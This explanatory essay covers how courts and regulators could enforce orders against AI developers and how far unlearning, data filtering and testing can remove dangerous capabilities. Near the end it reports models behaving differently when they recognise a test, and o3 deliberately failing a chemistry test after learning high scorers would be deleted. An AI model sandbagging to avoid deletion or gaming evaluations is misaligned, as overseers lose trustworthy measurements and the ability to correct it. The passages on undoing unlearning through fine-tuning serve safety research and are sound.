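OpenAI told Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model isn't currently feasible. That might be a good defence against an order to remove a book from existing weights and keep everything else the same. It would be a poor one if the order allowed the developer to retrain or delete the model, since great expense doesn't make compliance impossible. Anthropic, for instance, couldn't block only foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, as Perez recounts, but it could block everyone.

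### Who else has to obey

An injunction also binds outsiders who knowingly act in concert with the defendant. The anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd tested this rule after a US court ordered it to keep away from Japanese whaling ships. Its American organisation gave ships and money to foreign affiliates, which continued the campaign. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit held the American organisation in contempt. A developer that gave a model's weights to a foreign subsidiary after a deletion order would risk the same result.

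The duties of a platform that merely leaves a forbidden model online are less clear. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), another appeals court refused to enforce an injunction against a website that hadn't removed defamatory posts, because the site had done nothing to help the people who posted them since the order. A site that hosts downloadable weights could make the same argument. A cloud company that ran the model for the developer every day would find that argument harder to make, so a claimant should at least send it a copy of the order.

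### Apple's way of complying

In 2021 a court ordered Apple to stop prohibiting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that directed app users to other ways to pay. Apple normally took a 30% commission on digital purchases in apps. It considered either allowing links without a commission but restricting their design, or charging 27% and relaxing most of the restrictions, but it ultimately imposed both the commission and the restrictions.

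On a $10 purchase inside an app, the seller would pay Apple $3. On a purchase through a link, the seller would pay Apple $2.70 and a payment company more than 30 cents, so linking cost more. Apple also calculated how many customers would have to abandon a linked purchase before links stopped being worthwhile. It required buttons to match the page's background, which made them invisible. It also warned users that they were leaving for an "external website", a phrase its staff chose because it "sounds scary". The trial judge found no evidence that any developer had used links on these terms.

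The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025, reasoning that "prohibit" can mean to hinder severely, so a high enough commission is a prohibition. The invisible buttons and a rule that limited sellers to five text templates violated the injunction's wording. The court assumed that Apple's other design restrictions didn't violate the wording, but still held Apple in contempt because Apple had designed them to defeat the injunction.

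The trial judge had also gone too far, according to the opinion in Apple's appendix, by permanently banning all commissions on linked purchases when the injunction ruled out only prohibitive ones. The ban resembled a punishment because Apple could not end it by starting to comply.

An AI developer could easily copy Apple's approach by allowing the tests a court orders but making them too expensive to run. Suppose a court ordered a developer to let music publishers test its lyrics filter, and the developer charged them $5 a request. The 262,000 requests calculated earlier for testing every song in *Concord* would cost about $1.3 million.

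### The Supreme Court and an order's "spirit"

The Supreme Court will decide whether a judge can punish conduct that an injunction doesn't mention. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) contrasts the Ninth Circuit's approach with a rule that an order must "clearly and unambiguously" forbid the exact conduct. The court declined to hear Apple's other question, about the injunction's scope. Justice Elena Kagan refused on 13 August to pause the proceedings in the lower courts. Oral argument is set for 11 January 2027, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026).

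Apple (2026) argues that the contempt ruling rests on the "spirit" rule. Epic replied in November that Apple's standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (Law360, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). The US government supports neither side, but AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026) reports that it also considers the "spirit" rule wrong.

Both sides have a fair point. A developer should be able to tell from an order what it is allowed to do, especially when a mistake could cost millions. But nobody drafting an order in 2026 can list every way to rename, compress or retrain a model. If Apple wins, claimants will need broader definitions of the forbidden models, and judges may have to amend their orders more often.

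The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The injunction dates from September 2021 and took effect in January 2024. The contempt finding came in April 2025, and the Supreme Court will hear the case more than five years after the original order. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and had decided to retire it within about three years, so a similar dispute could easily outlast the model at issue.

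### What the fines amount to

German courts announce the maximum penalty in the judgment. Suno, for example, faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, or up to six months' detention, according to Munich Regional Court I. The claimant must apply for the fine, prove the breach and show that the defendant was at fault. A developer that has taken every reasonable precaution might therefore avoid a fine for an occasional forbidden output.

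GEMA pays for the testing needed to find breaches, but any fine goes to the state. To enforce all four bans before the judgment is final, GEMA would have to provide €600,000 in security. If it then lost on appeal, it would have to compensate Suno for the losses the enforcement caused, which could be much larger than the security.

The maximum fine of €250,000 is very small for a large developer. OpenAI said its revenue reached an annual rate of more than $20 billion in 2025, and it has probably grown since. At $20 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $2.3 million an hour, so the maximum fine is about eight minutes' revenue. A claimant would have to prove almost 700 breaches, each with the maximum fine, to cost the company 1% of a year's revenue. German courts can also treat closely connected acts as a single breach, so 700 similar outputs might not count as 700 breaches. The €10 million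 cap for each defendant in the Amsterdam case against Grok is about five hours of OpenAI's revenue.

US courts have no fixed ceiling on civil contempt fines. When Twitter was late in handing over data from Donald Trump's account in 2023, a judge had set a fine of $50,000 a day that doubled daily. Twitter complied three days late and owed

$50,000 + $100,000 + $200,000 = $350,000.

With the fine doubling daily, the company would have owed about $51 million after ten days and more than $52 billion after 20. A court is unlikely to collect a fine that large, but the company has a strong reason to comply in the first week. A doubling fine works best when the company can comply quickly and the court can easily check that it has, as with handing over data or switching off a service. It would make little sense for retraining, which takes months even if the developer wants to comply quickly.

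### Orders that cross borders

A court that has authority over a company can order it to act abroad. The main Canadian example is *Google v. Equustek* (2017). Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor of selling a copy of its product. The distributor ignored court orders and left the province, but kept selling online. A court then ordered Google, which wasn't accused of wrongdoing, to remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the order because removing results only in Canada would not have stopped the sales.

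Google then persuaded a federal court in California that the order conflicted with US law on internet companies' liability, and that court blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. The Canadian court still kept its order in place, because nothing in US law forced Google to show the websites. A worldwide order can therefore be valid in the country that issued it even if another country's courts won't help enforce it.

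CNIL fined Google €100,000 for removing links from its European search results but refusing to remove them worldwide. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't require worldwide removal, partly because other countries balance privacy and access to information differently. But the court didn't forbid national authorities from ordering worldwide removal after weighing those interests.

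Search results are easier to divide by country than model weights are. A developer can run a filter only for users in France, but if it retrains a model without a French novelist's book, it must either switch users everywhere to the new version or run two models. A deletion order has no natural territorial limit, because one surviving copy on a foreign server is enough to restore the model.

The Munich court's ban on using the six songs for training in the United States will be difficult to enforce there. American courts often enforce foreign damages awards, but they generally don't collect foreign penalties. GEMA's best chance of collecting fines is to find Suno's assets in Europe, such as money that German subscribers owe it. A developer with no European customers or property would face little risk of having to pay.

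### The free speech objection

US developers can also argue that an order violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech because a chatbot's answers are the developer's speech, or at least information that users have a right to receive. An injunction that forbids speech in advance is a prior restraint, which US courts usually presume to be unconstitutional.

The objection is strongest against a broad ban on "harmful" answers, because nobody can tell which lawful answers the developer would suppress to be safe. It is much weaker against an order not to reproduce the lyrics of 500 named songs after a court has found infringement. Copyright law has long allowed such injunctions.

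The first rulings on AI and free speech differ. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. In August 2025, another federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content on free speech grounds. That law restricted what people published with AI, so the ruling is little help in determining a company's rights over its model. The appeals court that paused Minnesota's nudification law gave no reasons, so its order doesn't help either.

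Apple's free speech defence failed because the app sellers, not Apple, wrote the links. The court contrasted Apple with editors and social media platforms, which combine other people's voices into "a distinctive expressive offering". An AI developer has a better argument than Apple because it deliberately trains a model to answer in a certain way. But it doesn't choose or foresee most answers, and it would be odd for a company to call a lyric the model outputs its own speech while blaming the user for producing it.

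Orders to delete weights raise the separate question of whether weights are protected speech. US appeals courts have held that source code can be, partly because programmers use it to communicate ideas, but nobody reads billions of weights that way. A developer might do better to argue that deletion also prevents every lawful answer the model could give, which supports a narrower remedy when one is available.

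### Monitors inside the company

A judge can appoint an expert to monitor whether a company complies with an order. In the US government's competition case against Microsoft, a 2002 judgment created a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code and staff. The judgment required Microsoft to give competitors technical documents that would let their software work with Windows. The committee's testing helped show that the documents were inadequate, and the court extended parts of the judgment until 2011.

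Epic's separate case against Google led to another three-person committee, in which each side chooses one member and those two choose the third. The appeals court suggested that the trial judge consider a similar committee to help set Apple's commission.

Besides an account with the service, a monitor enforcing the sample order on undressed photographs would need the company to provide a list of every model descended from versions 4.0 and 4.1, and records of which model answered each group of requests. The monitor would also need to hear about changes before release, interview engineers without their managers present, and compare the model's behaviour with the filter on and off. None of this would require the monitor to take away a copy of the weights, because the monitor could work on the company's machines.

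Monitoring would also have to be much faster than it was at Microsoft. Anthropic trained and released a new classifier for Fable in under three weeks, so a monitor who reported every six months could miss several versions. Few people both understand these systems well and have never worked for a large developer or one of its opponents. A committee with members from both sides partly solves this, but the company usually pays for it and may object to the cost.

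### Orders that governments undo

Even a clear and enforceable order may not last. In December 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering any service that generates customer reviews, alleging that users could produce large numbers of fake ones. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the agency cancelled the order on 22 December 2025. The cancellation was the first result of a White House plan for the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation.

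In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasons that the original complaint never described a violation. The complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a fake review written with Rytr, and the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. The commission's membership had changed since the original order, though the facts about Rytr were the same. The vote to set the order aside was 2-0, according to the FTC, and the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the original order.

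The FTC can cancel its own orders when facts or law change, or when it believes the public interest requires it. It normally has to notify the company and give it 30 days to respond, but Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived the notice and response period. A company will rarely oppose lifting a restriction on itself, and the process gives people who benefited from the order no obvious way to block a cancellation.

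The commission could cancel what remains of the Everalbum order in the same way. It would need a judge's approval to end the Ring, Alexa, Edmodo or Rite Aid orders, because federal courts issued those. A judge can lift an injunction after a significant change in facts or law, but Apple asked for this in September 2024 and lost. Rytr could start selling its review tool again as soon as the ban ended. If Everalbum destroyed its models as ordered, cancelling the order would not bring them back.

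## Can an order remove a dangerous capability?

The FTC's order against Everalbum identifies models by the data used to train them. A court that wants to make a model less dangerous can't do the same, because the model may have learned a dangerous skill from almost any of its training data.

In a data case, an expert can also compare the altered model with one retrained without the disputed records, as Gulati and Wunder did. An expert can't make that comparison for the skill of finding security flaws in software. A model learns this skill from source code, manuals, bug reports and discussions of repairs, which also teach it to write and fix programs. A model trained on none of this text couldn't program at all. Nobody knows which smaller set a developer could remove to get a model that programs well but can't find flaws. There may be no such set, since a programmer has to find a flaw before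 fixing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering training data can limit abilities as intertwined as hacking and cyber defence.

A complete list of dangerous documents might not be enough either. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image generators trained without any images that a safety filter had flagged. They still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time in one experiment, and the rate rose to 25.3% after further training on safe images only. A model can apparently build an unsafe picture from harmless parts. Expert knowledge of a virus may be easier to leave out, because it depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents.

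### The WMDP experiment

In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues made the first large attempt to measure and remove hazardous knowledge. They couldn't publish questions about how to build a weapon, so experts wrote multiple-choice questions about related knowledge, such as the research that a dangerous technique builds on. The original set had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. A later version has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

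To check that the questions were a fair stand-in, Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

The unlearning method, now usually called RMU, edits a model's internal representations of an unwanted topic. Li and colleagues applied it to two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Each question has four choices, so guessing gives a score of 25%.

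| Model | Biology | Computer security | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

A correction for guessing makes the change clearer. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k) / 4.

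By this formula, Zephyr knew about 54% of the biology answers before unlearning and 6% afterwards.

Zephyr lost little general knowledge but more in subjects close to the target. It kept most of its college biology but did far worse on introductory virology and computer security, which nurses and network administrators need. Li and colleagues didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

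Li and colleagues also tested whether an automated search could find a prompt that would draw out the knowledge. It succeeded quickly on the original Yi-34B but still hadn't succeeded on the altered one after seven hours, though they tried only one question from each field. This is encouraging for a model that people can reach only through its developer's service. But they acknowledged that their method doesn't stop anyone who has the weights from teaching the model the same material again.

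### How well the removal lasts

Later tests confirmed that this weakness is serious. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested well-known unlearning methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, and none prevented further training from restoring the biology knowledge.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that Zephyr's biology score was 26% after unlearning with negative preference optimization and 51% after three rounds of further training. In a related test, 60 training examples brought the score to 63%, close to the 65.5% that Li and colleagues had measured for the original model. With a more durable version of the method, the score reached only 36% after the same number of examples, but the test doesn't show how well that version would resist someone with many more examples.

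In the most informative recent study, *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of capital cities and the programming language Perl, from models with up to 8 billion weights. They wanted a method that would remove the target, leave related skills intact and survive tampering. None of the methods they tried met all three requirements.

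In one experiment, researchers edited models to forget geography. The deepest edits cut the models' scores to between 47% and 60% in one question format, but the same models identified the right answer every time in another format. An examiner who used only the first format would have concluded that much of the knowledge was gone.

The Perl experiments are closer to what a court would face with hacking skills. When Proud and Fram edited all the layers of a model, the share of Perl problems it could solve fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, so a developer would have trouble stopping at the right point. In three of five runs, the edit did too much damage to the model's ability in Bash, another programming language, before its Perl ability had fallen to the target level. When they tried to protect Bash during the edit, this happened in all five runs.

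Edits to a single layer caused less damage, but eight training examples restored at least half of the lost performance. Eight examples are too few to teach a programming language, so most of the skill must still have been in the weights. Larger models may behave differently, and Perl is only a rough stand-in for hacking. Still, if developers can't yet remove Perl without harming Bash, a court has little reason to expect them to remove attack skills without harming defensive ones.

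### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. In the strictest version, a program threw out documents that contained at least two terms from a list based on hazardous biology papers. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from the final stage. A milder version, which used a classifier to keep harmless documents in the final stage, removed about 5% of the documents from that stage. The classifier increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

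The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and they showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, suppressing the knowledge after training lowered scores slightly more than filtering did, but the suppression wore off quickly. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards had withstood.

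O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps isn't many, because someone who can run a hundred can usually run more. They expect suitable training text to be harder to get. They also found that a filtered model can use hazardous information included with the question. An order to retrain a model on filtered data would therefore achieve less if the service also let the model search the web. A user with the same search tool could find the information too, though a model might explain it better.

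Filtering probably works much better for some capabilities than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. This is a problem for a court, which would prefer to forbid something narrow.

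Some evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering weakened larger models more than smaller ones in the filtered subject, in tests of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Developers can also combine filtering with active suppression during training. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi did this with medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-weight model needed more than 20 times as much further training as a model trained with filtering alone.

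In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues dispute that missing knowledge explains why the *Deep Ignorance* models resist tampering. They argue that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. If they are right, a regulator can't rely on a list of filtered documents and has to test how well each model resists tampering.

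### How a court could measure a capability

A court needs a measure more closely tied to harm than a multiple-choice score. A model might answer every factual question about a virus correctly and still be unable to guide someone through months of laboratory work. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) explains that Amazon therefore combined automated tests with independent studies of how much its model helps people. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 71% on WMDP's chemistry questions, compared with 66% for Amazon's Nova Premier, but handled dangerous requests more safely. Because a model can have more knowledge than another and still help less readily with dangerous requests, an order should specify which of the two it limits.

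In a study of how much a model helps, researchers could give people without training a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Half would use the model and half only a search engine. If 30% of the first group succeed and 20% of the second, the model seems to have raised the success rate by ten percentage points. But with 40 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 40) ≈ 19 percentage points.

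The true effect could be zero, or almost three times the measured effect. Reducing the margin of error to five points would take about 570 people in each group. A court could order one such study to establish that the danger exists, but it would need a cheaper way to check compliance after every update, such as having experts grade the model's answers.

A model that fails a test may still have the capability, as Proud and Fram's geography results show. A crude test could also make a model with no knowledge of biology look moderately dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions.

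The expert should also test the exact file the developer will use or release. Developers often store finished weights with fewer digits than they used in training, and this rounding can cancel small edits. In some of Proud and Fram's Perl experiments, the saved copies showed only about 14% to 43% of the change measured during training.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that models sometimes perform differently when they are being monitored. In its safety tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, AISI could not rule out that the models had changed their behaviour because they recognised the evaluation.

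*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 test under conditions much like those of a deletion order. OpenAI's o3 model learned from a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out all the correct answers to a chemistry test, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. If a developer must delete any model that scores too high, a model being tested should not be able to find that out.

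Test scores can reveal deliberate failure. A model that lacks the knowledge being tested should get about 25% of four-choice questions right by guessing. If it gets only 10% of 200 questions right, it almost certainly can identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. But a model that deliberately scores about 25% would pass this check, so the expert should also compare its score with its scores in related subjects.

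### A ruling about one biological hazard

Suppose a regulator shows that a model gives untrained people expert help with a named virus, and a court rules that the model must stop. The judge first has to define expert help. The order might set a maximum score on a secret set of stand-in tasks graded by specialists, and let the model give published public health advice so that it can still answer a worried parent. The developer could then try four remedies, and how well each works depends heavily on who holds the weights.

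| Remedy | Weights | What the court could order | What the developer could do | What an expert could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Developer only | A maximum failure rate in every product | Train a new classifier, perhaps within weeks | Hidden test requests through ordinary accounts |
| Filter | Open | The same for the developer's own service | Supply a filter that other users can remove | The developer's service only |
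| Unlearn | Developer only | A maximum score with the filter off | Edit the weights, with some loss of virology | The old and new versions, in several question formats |
| Unlearn | Open | A new version, and no more downloads of the old one | Replace the file on its own page | Whether the new version resists further training |
| Retrain on filtered data | Developer only | A replacement by a set date | Train for months, at great cost | The filter, the training records and the new model |
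| Retrain on filtered data | Open | The same for the next release | Publish a safer model beside the old copies | The same, plus resistance to further training |
| Withdraw | Developer only | No access until the model passes | Switch it off within hours | Public access, and internal use with an inspector |
| Withdraw | Open | No more hosting or downloads | Take down its own copies | Public websites, but not private machines |

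For a model that only the developer can run, the filter is the obvious first step, though it won't be perfect. A UK government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that AISI's testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the time they needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. If the filter's failures could be very serious, the court could order the developer to withdraw the model while building the filter, much as the June 2026 directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

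Unlearning is more useful as a second layer behind the filter. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past the filter and the altered model can give expert help in a tenth of those cases, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which may be too optimistic. The poor durability of unlearning matters less here because ordinary users of the service can't change the model's weights. The developer would have to test the model again after updating it, and the order should cover any service that lets customers train the model further.

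The edit would probably also harm legitimate work on vaccines. Li and colleagues suggest that developers give the public the altered model and let approved researchers use the original. The court would then have to allow an exception to its order and say who approves the researchers.

Retraining would give the most durable result, but the court couldn't rely on an order to leave out only data about the virus, because papers on related viruses teach many of the same techniques. The filter might have to cover much of virology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers already do some basic filtering. They could therefore add the virus to their filters for the next model at much lower cost than a special training run. Researchers are also developing ways to concentrate hazardous knowledge in a small part of the weights during training.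 The developer could then remove that part from the public version and keep a full version for approved users.

None of the four remedies affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so even perfect compliance wouldn't achieve the result the ruling describes.

### Before release or afterwards

Some people conclude that safety rulings should bind developers before release, when one company holds the weights and a regulator can require filtering and independent tests while the model is still easy to withhold. The experiments support this view for open-weight models. Filtering has lasted longer than edits to finished models, and Proud and Fram conclude that such edits alone are not currently enough to show that an open release is safe.

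A rule that applies before release should still not require that a capability be impossible to restore. As Proud and Fram point out, someone with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch, so a developer can only make recovery more expensive. A regulator could instead require the model to stay below a set score on a test of that capability after independent experts have given it an agreed amount of further training. The developer would know what it has to achieve, though the regulator would have to raise the amount of further training as training gets cheaper.

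Tests before release will miss some dangers, and a model may become more capable once people connect it to new tools. Perez argues that failures in complex systems are normal and that some AI systems will have to be stopped after release, whatever rules apply beforehand. He would require developers to maintain a shutdown mechanism at every point where someone could stop an AI agent, and would let authorities give emergency orders to the companies that supply the agent's infrastructure.

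An order issued after release can reduce risk even if it can't reach every copy. Suppose 1,000 people a year would seek help with the virus from an open-weight model, and 900 of them would use a commercial hosting service because they can't run a large model themselves. An order that makes the main services block such requests could stop most of the 900. The other 100 would keep their access, and they may include the most skilled and determined people. If so, the order would reduce the number of attempts by more than it reduces the danger.

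A regulator should therefore demand more before release if the developer plans to publish the weights. No later decision will cover every copy, so the regulator should insist on tests of how well the model resists further training. If the developer keeps the weights, the regulator can accept more uncertainty at first, because it can still order the developer to improve the filter or shut down the service.
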